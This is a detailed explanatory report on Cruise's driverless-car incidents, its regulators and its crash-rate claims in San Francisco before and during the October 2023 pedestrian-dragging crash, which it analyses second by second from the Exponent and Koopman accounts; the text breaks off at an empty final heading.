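# Cruise's incident record before the October 2023 pedestrian-dragging crash, and whether it gave warning

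## What was Cruise running in San Francisco, and who recorded its incidents?

Cruise was the self-driving car company of General Motors (GM). It began in San Francisco in 2013, and GM bought it in 2016 and later owned about 79 percent of its holding company, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation of the crash, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. From 2021 it carried passengers around the city in cars with nobody at the wheel. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan threw a pedestrian into the path of one of those cars, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. For more than a year before the crash, Cruise cars had been stopping in the middle of streets, holding up buses and getting in the way of fire crews.

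Driverless operation means driving on public roads with no safety driver in the car. Quinn Emanuel dates Cruise's driverless ride service from September 2021. In a blog post on its safety record, Cruise (2023) said that its cars covered their first million driverless miles in the fifteen months to February 2023, which would put the start nearer November. Nearly all of those miles were in San Francisco. According to the CPUC's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023), Prashanthi Raman, Cruise's vice president of global government affairs, told a public hearing on 7 August 2023 that the cars had driven almost 2.1 million driverless miles in the city between 1 January and 18 July. She put the running total at over 3 million. Cruise therefore drove about twice as far in those six and a half months as it had in its first fifteen, so the incident counts that follow would have risen in 2023 even if the cars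 had driven exactly as well as before.

### How the car drives, and how it stops

The car in the October crash was a small electric hatchback built on the Chevrolet Bolt platform. Cruise had added its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the car without a human driver. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash and published Exponent's analysis with much of the detail blacked out, though enough is left to follow the main steps.

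Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, scan the car's surroundings. Perception software picks out objects in that data, classifies each one (car, pedestrian) and tracks it under an identifying number. A deep-learning model then predicts where each object will go from its motion and the layout of the scene. Finally, planning software chooses what the car does, such as yielding or changing course. If the perception software puts a pedestrian in the wrong place, that error can carry through to the prediction and the plan.

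The system also monitors itself for faults. Cruise sorted them into five "degraded states":

- In the first, the car carries on for the rest of the day.
- In the second, it can finish its trip under tighter limits and go back for repair.
- In the third, it pulls over to a safe spot at the side of the road.
- In the fourth, part of the main driving system has failed, and a backup slows the car gradually while steering it clear of places like intersections.
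- In the fifth, the main system has failed completely and the car stops quickly in its lane.

In the last three states the car shifts into park, puts its hazard lights on and waits for a field team.

Engineers and regulators call such a stop a minimal risk condition. It is the safe, controlled stop that an automated car must reach when it cannot continue. The name is a little misleading, because the risk is minimal only compared with driving on. A car that stops in the only lane of a busy street may be working as designed and still block everyone behind it, which is one reason to prefer a stop at the roadside. Exponent reports that Cruise programmed its cars to pull over after some collisions to get them out of traffic.

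Remote assistance staff in an operations centre advised the cars on how to proceed but did not steer them. Greg Dieterich, who ran Cruise's San Francisco market, described their work at the August hearing. They could see a car's exact position, the view from its outside cameras, its lidar map and the objects that the ADS had detected. They could, for instance, confirm the correct path when a car could not determine it, and they could also command a car to make a minimal risk stop. The ADS contacted them automatically whenever it detected an emergency vehicle.

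Sometimes none of this got the car moving. A stall is an unplanned stop after which the car does not resume driving by itself. If field staff had to go to the car, Cruise logged the stall as a vehicle retrieval event (VRE).

### Three regulators and a city without a permit to give

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, did not license Cruise's driving. Federal law let a manufacturer fit an ADS to a car that met the ordinary safety standards and put it on the road, subject to state rules. NHTSA's power was over defects. It could demand information, investigate, and see that a company recalled a dangerous vehicle or piece of software.

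California split the rest between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judged whether the technology was fit for public roads. It issued permits for testing and for commercial deployment, approved the places, hours and conditions in which the cars could drive, and could suspend a permit if it found the cars unsafe. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers, decided whether Cruise could carry the public and charge fares. The CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Ruling Setting Status Conference/All Party Meeting* (2023) calls the two roles complementary. In practice the CPUC left it to the DMV to assess the cars' technical ability and looked mainly at a company's written plan for keeping passengers safe.

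The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) lists three CPUC authorisations that Cruise held at the same time by the summer of 2023. Cruise could run paid driverless rides in parts of San Francisco from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., paid rides with a safety driver across the whole city at any hour, and free driverless rides across the whole city at any hour. The hour, the street and the fare helped determine which permit covered a trip, and the permit affected which crashes Cruise had to report, and to whom.

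San Francisco could enforce traffic law and local ordinances, but it had no authority over permits. It could only object in the CPUC's proceedings, which it did often. Much of what is known about the stalls comes from the evidence the city gathered to support those objections.

### What Cruise had to report

The firmest crash-reporting rules were federal. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles on public roads if the automated driving system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact or during the crash. It defined a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car could also count as involved without touching anything if its driving contributed to someone else's collision.

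Companies had to report a crash within one day, and update the report on the tenth, if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag, led to a tow-away or involved a vulnerable road user (a pedestrian, cyclist or other person on the road outside a vehicle). NHTSA later allowed five days where there was only a tow-away or an air bag. Companies reported all other ADS crashes monthly. They could ask NHTSA to keep their written account of a crash confidential.

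That covers a fairly wide range of crashes but almost nothing else. Companies did not have to report a car that blocked an intersection for twenty minutes, or one that drove into a fire scene without hitting anything. NHTSA said it would also consider non-crash incidents and could open investigations based on them, but it had to learn about them some other way. Companies still don't have to report these incidents. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA rejected requests to add near-misses, partly because of the extra burden on companies.

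SFMTA and SFCTA, San Francisco's two transportation agencies, described larger gaps in the state rules in their *Joint Post Workshop Comments* (June 2023). They wrote that the DMV required no crash reports for driving under its deployment permits, and that the CPUC required none under its pilot permits, which covered free rides. If so, a car driving under both permits at once could crash without Cruise having to report it to either state agency. The city agencies also found that DMV, CPUC and NHTSA records showed significantly different numbers of crashes in San Francisco for the same period. No California regulator required reports of unplanned stops.

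The city seems to have been right about the reporting requirements, although it was arguing against Cruise's expansion at the time and Cruise told the CPUC that the existing requirements were sufficient. The CPUC conceded in its August resolution that its reporting rules might not give it enough information to judge safety problems as they emerged, and one of its commissioners had already proposed new rules.

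The gaps affected the crash figures. Cruise counted 36 collisions in its first million driverless miles, while the CPUC's resolution lists 5, none with injuries. Both figures can be correct, because the resolution counts only collisions under the paid driverless permit since June 2022. The resolution also states that no reported incident had caused bodily harm to passengers or the public, which is harder to defend. The CPUC attached to it a crash report from June 2022 in which a driverless Cruise car and a Toyota collided, and people from both cars received medical treatment for what the report called allegedly minor injuries.

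### Counting stops that nobody had to report

There was no shared definition of a stall. By August 2023, the CPUC had three totals, one of them from Waymo, the only company besides Cruise with permission to carry passengers without a driver.

| Who counted | Period | What went into the count | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 29 May to 31 December 2022 | Unplanned stops that someone reported to 911, any company's cars, mostly Cruise's | 92 |
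| Cruise | 1 January to 18 July 2023 | Stalls that needed field staff, with or without a passenger | 177 |
| Waymo | 1 January to 30 June 2023 | Stops during public rides, in a place other road users would not expect, that ended with someone retrieving the car | 58 |

The increase from 92 to 177 can't be read as a trend, because the city and Cruise counted different events. If a Cruise car blocks a lane for five minutes until remote assistance gets it moving, the city counts the stop if a bystander calls 911, but Cruise never does. Cruise's total does include a car that sits on an empty street at four in the morning until a field team arrives, which the city's total probably misses. Raman told the hearing that "unexpected stop" did not translate directly to anything Cruise tracked. SFMTA and SFCTA had asked for a single test, a stop of at least 30 seconds that needed human help or ended with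 the car's removal, but the CPUC had not adopted one.

Interference with emergency crews was even harder to count. Cruise searched its 177 retrieval records for key words and found two that involved San Francisco first responders. That method can only find cases in which the car got stuck and staff had to collect it, so it would miss a car that drove through an emergency scene without getting stuck.

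### Timeline, 2021 to 2 October 2023

- **29 June 2021:** NHTSA orders companies to report automated-vehicle crashes.
- **September 2021:** Cruise starts its driverless ride service, by Quinn Emanuel's dating.
- **5 November 2021:** Cruise applies to the CPUC to charge for driverless rides.
- **June 2022:** The CPUC approves paid rides at night in part of the city. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* admits that, with so little service so far, the safety risks are hard to quantify.
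- **16 December 2022:** Cruise asks to charge across the whole city at all hours.
- **February 2023:** Cruise passes one million driverless miles.
- **25 May 2023:** A CPUC commissioner proposes new reporting rules.
- **7 August 2023:** The CPUC holds its hearing on driverless cars and first responders.
- **10 August 2023:** The CPUC grants Cruise's request by three votes to one, as reported in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023).
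- **16 August 2023:** San Francisco asks the CPUC to suspend the new permission, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*.
- **11 September 2023:** The city applies for a rehearing.
- **2 October 2023:** A Cruise car drags a pedestrian at 5th and Market Streets.

### The question

The CPUC had written in August that minor incidents and near misses "may be important leading indicators", a reason to act before serious incidents occur. Cruise's earlier incidents could have foreshadowed what the car did on 2 October in two ways. One of them might have been a precursor in the strict sense, a less harmful event with the same cause, so that an engineer who traced the first fault would have found the second. Or the stalls, collisions and blocked fire engines might have had other causes but still shown, taken together, that Cruise was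 putting cars on the street faster than it understood them. The first possibility can be checked against what the software did in each case, but the second is much harder to test, especially with counts like these.

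## How did the car come to drag the pedestrian?

Just under twelve seconds passed between the Nissan hitting the pedestrian and the Cruise car's final stop. For the last seven seconds, the Cruise car was moving with her underneath it, and its software was not tracking her.

Almost everything public about those seconds comes from Exponent's analysis, which Cruise attached to its 2024 filing. Exponent worked from the car's logs and camera footage, inspected the car and questioned Cruise's engineers, but it could not guarantee that the material Cruise gave it was accurate or complete. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) noted Exponent's reputation for working with defendants. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who has worked on self-driving safety for more than 25 years, pieced together a clearer timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*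 (2024). He is much more critical of Cruise than Exponent was, but he used the same filing, so his agreement with Exponent about a fact does not independently confirm it.

### The crash, second by second

At 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car and the Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light to cross Market Street. The Cruise car was in the right-hand lane and had nobody in it. After the light turned green, the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked from right to left, across the Cruise car's lane and into the Nissan's, and stopped there because of oncoming traffic.

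The times below start from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian. They come from Exponent, and Koopman read the two earliest speeds off Exponent's graph.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk | about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | about 15 mph |
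| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
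| 3.8 | Its traction control reacts to her body resisting the motion | moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop | moving |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Between the two impacts, the Nissan carried the pedestrian on its hood and then its roof as it swerved left over the centre line and back to the right. She landed face down in front of the Cruise car. According to Koopman, the car's left rear wheel ended up on her legs.

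Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have missed the pedestrian if its software had called for the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before contact. She landed in the car's lane at that moment, when the car was 21.5 feet from hitting her, so a system that waited for her to land would have had to react instantly to avoid her. The car took about half a second to react, and braking had slowed it by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. Slightly quicker braking might have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

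A system that reacted to the Nissan's impact would have had two more seconds. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even then, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures. When the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car was still roughly 75 feet from the point where it later struck her, and it could stop in less than a third of that distance. Exponent's figures better support its conclusion that a human driver would probably have hit her too. It allows a driver 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and at least 1.1 seconds to brake, for a total of at least 3.1 seconds, and only 2.9 were available.

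### A collision in the next lane

The car had already been tracking the pedestrian for half a minute, and it was also tracking the Nissan. By 4.8 seconds before contact, the paths it predicted for the two were consistent with a collision. But its planning software only checked whether either path would conflict with the car's own, and Exponent found that it did not consider whether the Nissan and the pedestrian might hit each other. The car edged to the right within its lane, perhaps because the pedestrian was standing in the next lane, and kept accelerating.

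Koopman treats this as a gap in the design that Cruise could have foreseen. Cruise staff had called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". In a shorter paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman suggests that a car could simply slow down beside a likely crash to give itself more time to respond. The software would not have to predict where a person would land after tumbling over a moving car, which was probably impractical. This seems right, and Exponent comes close to conceding it by listing the car's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter its lane as a contributing factor.

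Koopman also objects to what the car did earlier, when she was walking across its own lane. It more than doubled its speed in those 2.6 seconds because its model predicted, correctly, that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He argues that the acceleration may still have broken California's traffic law, which requires a driver approaching someone in a crosswalk to exercise due care. The driver must slow down "or take any other action" necessary for the pedestrian's safety, so the violation is less clear-cut than he sometimes makes it sound. His practical point, that a slower car would have had more room when she came back into its lane, doesn't depend on the law.

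### Losing track of the pedestrian

Soon after the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software began to lose track of her. It stopped tracking her about two seconds before the car reached her, then detected her intermittently, and last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before contact. After that it detected only that something occupied the space in front of the car.

That was enough to make the car brake. Cruise had programmed the system to treat any object it could not classify as a possible vulnerable road user, and Koopman counts this among the things that went right. Exponent does not blame the failed classification for the pull-over, because this programming meant the software would have put her in the same category when it chose what to do after the collision, whether or not it had labeled her a pedestrian.

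The car had a poor estimate of the pedestrian's position just before impact. It relied on lidar sensors to locate nearby objects, and they could hardly detect her because she was lying so close to the front of the car. Only one leg was in their view, bent upwards and out towards the Nissan's lane.

Koopman says the software in effect forgot the pedestrian. It had recorded an image of the Nissan hitting a pedestrian a few feet away, and less than three seconds later the car hit something small and unidentified in the next lane. A human driver would connect the two events at once, but the software did not. When it lost track of her, it did not account for the possibility that she was still nearby.

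### Why the car pulled over

The Collision Detection Subsystem determined what the car did next. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the car would in many cases pull over out of traffic and in others stop and stay where it was, depending on who or what else was involved, where the impact was, and how severe it seemed.

Exponent's report, though redacted, describes more of the procedure. The subsystem combined several streams of data and registered a possible collision when the result passed a threshold that varied with the situation. It then sorted the other party into one of only two groups: motor vehicles and other large objects, or vulnerable road users and other small objects. It also classified the impact as front, rear, left or right. From these and other variables it estimated how likely the collision was to have injured someone, and that estimate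 determined how the car would stop.

To find the point of impact, the subsystem looked up where the car's tracking software had last placed the object. On 2 October the tracking was wrong, so the subsystem placed the pedestrian at the side of the car, although the front bumper had hit her. It therefore judged the collision less severe and ordered what Cruise called an "outermost lane stop", moving the car to the lane nearest the edge of the road and stopping there. It would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal collision.

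But the car was already in that lane, with only a bike lane, marked off by flexible posts, to its right. According to Exponent, the car had met the location requirement for an outermost lane stop when it first stopped, and it should have had no reason to move. It moved because its stored map had the edge of the outermost lane in the wrong place.

Exponent calls the side-collision error the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. Cruise added in its statement on the findings that the map error was "not a leading cause". On this street, however, both errors seem to have been necessary. With a correct map, the car would apparently have stayed still despite misjudging the collision. The best argument for Exponent's ranking is that the map error was local. On a road where the car was in fact in an inner lane, the side-collision error could have sent it across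 to the edge without any map error.

Neither error explains why a Cruise car would drive anywhere after hitting something it had identified as a person. The subsystem had correctly grouped the pedestrian with vulnerable road users, and it still made the car pull over. So Cruise had evidently decided that its cars could move by themselves after at least some side collisions with people. Koopman considers this the more serious fault, because sensors and maps will always be wrong sometimes. He thinks the car should establish where every nearby person is, including anyone who might be underneath it, before it moves.

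Exponent identified no hardware failure or software malfunction that could have contributed to the crash. But Koopman points out that a system with no broken parts can still be unfit for a situation it encounters, which engineers call a functional insufficiency. In this crash, the subsystem received a wrong position and responded as Cruise had designed it to.

Exponent said that an alert human driver would have been aware of some sort of impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

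### Signs that something was underneath

The car's first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second. It then drove on while its sensors picked up more evidence of the pedestrian's presence.

The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to the wide-angle camera on the left side of the car from the moment of contact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. Koopman suspects that Cruise had not trained it on images of legs sticking out from under the car, which is plausible because few such images can exist. He concludes that the car could have avoided the dragging without an extra sensor underneath it if the software had recognised her legs in the side camera's footage.

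There were mechanical signs too. The anti-lock brakes had activated when the front wheel ran over her, and two seconds after the car set off again, its traction control reacted to the resistance from her body. The system had no way to infer from these signals that someone was under the car.

The car eventually stopped for a different reason. Its left rear wheel had been turning at a different rate from the others, and once the accumulated difference grew large enough, the car's self-monitoring put it into one of its degraded states. Exponent writes that this caused an immediate stop. Koopman notes that a gradual stop fits Cruise's own definitions better, and the timing supports him. The car took another three seconds to stop, although at the average deceleration of its first stop, it could have stopped from its top dragging speed in under one second.

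Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet. According to Quinn Emanuel, the software could otherwise have kept the car moving for as much as 100 feet, or a whole block, while searching for a safe place to stop.

### The answer the car did not wait for

Koopman found that the car requested guidance from remote assistance after the collision but began to pull over without waiting for a reply. Fortune (2024) reports that a three-second video of the crash went to agents in Scottsdale, Arizona, and that the car was already pulling over by the time the video appeared on their screens.

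In notes for a meeting with NHTSA on 3 October, Cruise's director of systems integrity, Matthew Wood, offered a different explanation: remote assistance had classified the crash as a minor collision, for which the car was designed to pull over. But the remote assistance staff in Arizona could not have assessed the crash in the twentieth of a second before the car moved. Two weeks later, after first briefings that had not mentioned the dragging, Cruise confirmed to the DMV that the car had started moving without human input.

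Waiting for the remote operators might well have helped. According to Cruise's notes from its own interviews, one operator had seen the "ped flung onto hood of AV" and had heard the bumps, while another saw the car already pulling over. The notes are second-hand, and Quinn Emanuel could not question either operator, but someone who had seen the pedestrian thrown onto the hood would have had good reason to keep the car still. The wait would also have been short, since by Koopman's estimate the operators were connected within five seconds of the impact.

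Still, waiting for a remote operator is safe only if the operator answers correctly. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagines an operator who tells the car it may pull over and then misses the signs that it is dragging someone. An operator who has only a short video clip and other cars waiting could make that mistake. Koopman prefers a safety driver in the car, who would probably have noticed running over a person.

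According to Exponent, Cruise let its cars move after a collision, before anyone had looked, to get them away from active traffic. Koopman suggests that public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking streets may have encouraged this design, but he cites no document to support this. If he is right, the earlier stalls are connected to the dragging, because the manoeuvre that made the collision worse was partly a response to cars sitting in the road.

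### The recall

Cruise submitted its recall report on 2 November 2023, a month after the crash, but NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), the letter acknowledging the recall, dates the report 7 November and numbers it 23E-086.

The recall covered 950 units of Cruise's driverless software, produced from 26 October 2021 to 26 October 2023, and Cruise estimated that all of them had the defect. Those dates span almost the whole life of the driverless service, so the defect was probably present in the cars involved in most of Cruise's earlier driverless incidents. It is unclear whether any of those incidents could have exposed it, because Cruise described the trigger narrowly. It said the car might wrongly pull over after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

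The remedy was an update to the Collision Detection Subsystem. Cruise stated that a car with the new software would have remained stationary on 2 October, but did not explain why in the recall report. The update may have improved how accurately the subsystem located an impact, or it may have kept cars stationary after a wider range of collisions, which would have been the more robust fix.

Cruise also spent about three weeks reviewing its past driving data and running extensive simulations of comparable situations to estimate how often the problem might recur. On 26 October it concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur, on average, once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, a tenfold range that shows how imprecise the estimate was. The estimate covers only these dangerous collisions. The subsystem might have registered impacts on the wrong side of the car more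 often than that, in collisions where the mistake made no difference.

There were few collisions with pedestrians in which the defect could have appeared. Two weeks after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation, covers 2,759 reports that Cruise identified, about avoiding pedestrians and about the cars' behaviour after collisions. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five involved a collision with one, and three of those caused injury.

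NHTSA closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise no longer had any cars on the road. The recall addressed what a car did after a collision, but not whether it would accelerate past a pedestrian standing in another vehicle's path.

### Five links to compare

Several things had to go wrong in turn for the car to drag the pedestrian. An earlier incident might share one of them without resembling the whole crash, so checking for each one separately is a fairer way to test for a precursor than asking whether any earlier incident looked similar.

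| Link | What failed on 2 October | What would count as the same failure earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the danger | The software did not consider a collision between two other road users | A car drives on without allowing for a crash or conflict developing beside it |
| Tracking the person | The software lost the pedestrian and misplaced her at close range | A car loses or misplaces a person or object right next to it |
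| Classifying the collision | The subsystem took a frontal impact for a side impact | A car misjudges what it has hit, or where |
| Moving again | The design allowed a pull-over after hitting a presumed person, and a map error set it off | A car moves after a collision when it should stay still |
| Consulting staff | The car alerted remote assistance and moved before anyone could answer | A car makes a risky move without waiting for the help it has asked for |

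Some of these links are more useful as warnings than others. A failure to see danger in the next lane could have warned Cruise that one of its cars might hit somebody, but not that the car would then drive off with the person underneath. The strongest evidence of that risk would be an earlier collision after which a Cruise car misjudged the impact or moved when it should have stayed put, even if nobody was hurt. Stalls are weaker evidence because they involved cars failing to move.

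## What were Cruise's earlier collisions like?

Only one of the 36 collisions in Cruise's first million driverless miles led to a reported injury. Cruise attributed most of the 36 to distracted or reckless human drivers. Five involved a vulnerable road user. Cruise said that in all five, the person made contact with a stationary car, and nobody reported an injury.

"Stationary" could cover different events, such as a pedestrian bumping into a car at a red light or a cyclist riding into one that had just braked to a halt. If Cruise's account is right, no driverless Cruise car drove into a pedestrian or cyclist in those million miles. The Collision Detection Subsystem may still have had to choose a response, because Cruise's sensors could pick up "the lightest tap of a hand" and might have registered even a touch on a waiting car as a collision. Cruise did not say in its summary what the five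 cars did next.

### The human benchmark

Thirty-six collisions in a million miles is about one every 28,000 miles. Cruise put the US average for 2021 at one reported collision every 515,000 miles, which would make its record more than 18 times worse. Cruise argued, reasonably, that the national figure makes human drivers look too safe. The figure leaves out unreported minor collisions, counts a two-car collision once instead of once per car, and includes millions of miles on quiet rural roads.

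Another reason, according to *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) from the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), is that national data show what kinds of roads crashes happen on but not how many miles people drive on each kind, so nobody can use them to calculate a crash rate for city streets. UMTRI therefore worked with Cruise, GM and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) to study ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. They recorded 5.6 million miles of ordinary driving in cars fitted with instruments.

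In April 2023 Cruise used this study to estimate that a human ride-hail driver in the city had a collision at least once every 20,000 miles. It claimed that its cars had 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers, 92 percent fewer as the main contributor, and 73 percent fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

One collision per 20,000 miles is 50 per million, so Cruise's 36 collisions would be only 28 percent fewer, not 54 percent. Cruise explained that it had matched detection thresholds, which means leaving out contacts too slight for the instruments in the human study to detect. The published percentages fit a count of 23 collisions against 50 for human drivers, and 2 against 25 for collisions with the driver as main contributor. If those counts are right, Cruise left out 13 of the 36.

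The benchmark changed to one crash every 15,414 miles in September, when UMTRI published the study and Cruise summarised it in *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*. This is consistent with April's "fewer than 20,000", but Cruise called the April figures coarse and said it would use the precise ones from then on.

No single method caught every crash. UMTRI studied a larger fleet, while VTTI studied fewer cars with better instruments. Some cars were in both studies, so the researchers could compare what each method detected in them. To calculate the precise figure, Cruise then developed a statistical model that combined the counts and corrected for crashes that either method had missed.

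| Kind of crash | Human crashes per million miles | Miles per crash | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 64.9 | 15,414 | Detected crashes, corrected for missed ones |
| Meaningful risk of injury | 11.8 | 85,027 | 66 crashes that the researchers graded as worse than minor |
| Driver the main contributor | 32.4 | 30,829 | Half of all crashes, by assumption |

Comparing Cruise with a higher human collision rate makes its record look better, even though its cars drove no differently. Against the September benchmark, 23 collisions would be 65 percent fewer than human drivers had, and all 36 would be 45 percent fewer.

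The study was a serious attempt at a difficult comparison and is much more useful than the national average, but it has several weaknesses as a test of Cruise's cars. The driving dates from 2016 to 2018. Cruise described the study area as the whole city apart from faster roads, and did not mention matching the time of day, although UMTRI lists that among the factors that affect crash rates. Cruise's paid driverless rides ran only at night, when fewer people but perhaps more drunk drivers are about. GM also owned UMTRI's fleet through a subsidiary, and Cruise did the further analysis of injury risk and responsibility itself.

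The claim about responsibility is the weakest of the three because Cruise assumed that human drivers were the main contributor to half of their crashes and decided for itself which collisions its own cars had mainly caused.

In the injury comparison, the September benchmark automatically treated any human crash with a vulnerable road user as severe enough to count, but Cruise did not apply that rule to its own record. If it had, the five times such road users came into contact with its stationary cars would also have counted. Together with the one injury collision, that makes at least 6 in a million miles. This is about half the human rate, a smaller reduction than the 73 percent Cruise claimed. However, the instruments in the human study may not have detected people brushing against parked cars, in which case it would be fair to exclude such contacts from both records.

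Other companies had the same difficulty. Waymo's researchers adjusted for underreporting and unequal reporting thresholds in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), which covered 7.14 million miles without a human driver. Cruise's 73 percent figure also implies only about three collisions with a risk of injury, a count consistent with a true rate anywhere from under one to nearly nine per million miles. Even nine would be below the human rate, but only by about a quarter.

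The City and County of San Francisco (2023) told NHTSA in August that there were still too few driverless miles to draw statistically significant conclusions about crash rates. It wanted regulators to look at near misses and sudden braking as well. Cruise had conceded in April that its record was only beginning to gain statistical power, but it called the comparison "compelling evidence" that its cars were making roads safer.

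A collision rate couldn't have revealed the fault behind the dragging, because it counts a collision the same whether the car stops after hitting someone or drives on. The details of individual collisions are more informative, and Cruise explained fairly fully how three of them happened.

### The left turn, 3 June 2022

The only injury collision in the first million miles happened while a Cruise car was making an unprotected left turn (across oncoming traffic without a green arrow). Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise said in its recall report that its software expected the other car to turn right, into the Cruise car's path.

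A safety feature called the reflexive planner then braked hard to avoid a front-end collision, and the Cruise car stopped partway through its turn. But the other driver left the turning lane, went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car. People in both cars had apparently minor injuries.

Police found the other driver most at fault, for speeding in a right-turn lane. Cruise told NHTSA that, of two risks, its system had chosen the one less likely to end in a serious collision. That seems a fair defence of the braking, given the software's prediction that the other driver would obey the lane markings. The prediction is harder to defend, because that driver was already well over the speed limit. Cruise also said that its updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash, so the car had a better option.

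In response, Cruise disabled unprotected left turns across the fleet and shrank the area where its cars drove. It installed the new software on 6 July and then gradually restored the turns. In August it filed recall 22E-072, which covered 80 cars, after NHTSA suggested a recall as the right way to inform the public. Cruise called the crash a "singular, exceptional event" and noted that its driverless cars had made more than 123,560 unprotected left turns before the update.

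In this case, braking left the car stopped across the path of a speeding driver, although braking is normally safe when a car's software has low confidence.

### The bus, 23 March 2023

In the next collision, which was not another driver's fault, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a bus run by Muni, San Francisco's transit service. The bus was articulated, meaning it had two sections connected by a flexible joint.

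The bus had pulled out from a stop ahead of the Cruise car. The car's software detected both sections of the bus at first, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the lane. The bus then slowed. According to Cruise, the software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car started braking too late, even though the back of the bus was slowing directly in front of it.

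Nobody was in the Cruise car, and InsideEVs reported that Cruise knew of no injuries. The car had light damage and the bus had little or none.

Cruise accepted that its software had caused the collision. It had introduced the flaw in a release on 12 January, ten weeks earlier, so any tests it ran on that release had missed it. Cruise fixed the software in every affected car on 25 March, two days after the crash, and filed recall 23E-029, covering 300 cars, on 3 April.

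On 2 October the software failed to account for a pedestrian it could no longer track. In the bus collision, it accounted for an unseen object but relied too heavily on a prediction of how that object was moving. An engineer could have drawn a general lesson from the bus collision about how the software handled objects it could no longer detect. The update seems to have been narrower, since Cruise described both the defect and the remedy in terms of articulated vehicles.

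### The fire truck, 17 August 2023

At 10:23 p.m. on 17 August, a Cruise car with one passenger entered the intersection of Turk and Polk Streets on a green light, and a fire truck hit it. The truck was on an emergency call with its lights and siren on. Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* quotes Cruise as saying that an ambulance took the passenger away with injuries the company believed were not severe.

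Greg Dieterich gave the company's explanation in *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023). Buildings at the corner hid vehicles on the cross street until they were very close to the intersection. The fire truck had also moved into the oncoming lane to get around a red light, which made its path harder to predict. The Cruise car identified the truck almost as soon as it came into view, detected the risk of a collision and braked, but did not stop in time.

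The siren is a problem for this account because a human driver who hears one near a blind intersection can slow down before seeing anything. Dieterich wrote that the car identified the siren as soon as it could distinguish it from background noise, but he did not say how many seconds before the collision that was, or whether the car slowed down in response. The braking he described came after the car detected a risk of collision.

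InsideEVs reported that Cruise had updated its cars to slow down when they detected a siren and to recognise different sirens better, which suggests that the earlier software did not always slow the cars for a siren alone. It isn't certain that Cruise made these changes because of the crash, or even after it. A Cruise spokesperson did not give NBC Bay Area exact dates, saying only that the updates had come in within the past few months and that some had begun earlier in the year.

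Fault is less clear here than in the other two collisions. Cruise emphasised that its car had a green light, but drivers must give way to a fire truck on a call even when their light is green. San Francisco police did not say whether the car had yielded, according to KION's *Cruise self-driving car, San Francisco fire truck collide*. Fortune (2023) called the truck's position in the oncoming lane "little excuse", which is partly fair, since fire trucks often use the wrong side of the road to pass stopped traffic. The blocked view did hinder the car, though, and without the timing of the siren nobody outside Cruise can say how much of the delay was avoidable.

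Cruise had another collision the same night. IoT World Today's *Cruise to Cut Self-Driving Taxi Fleet in Half After Crashes* describes footage of a Dodge driving into the side of an empty Cruise car at Mission and 26th Streets. The next day, the DMV had Cruise halve its active fleet while the agency investigated.

### Hard braking and collisions from behind

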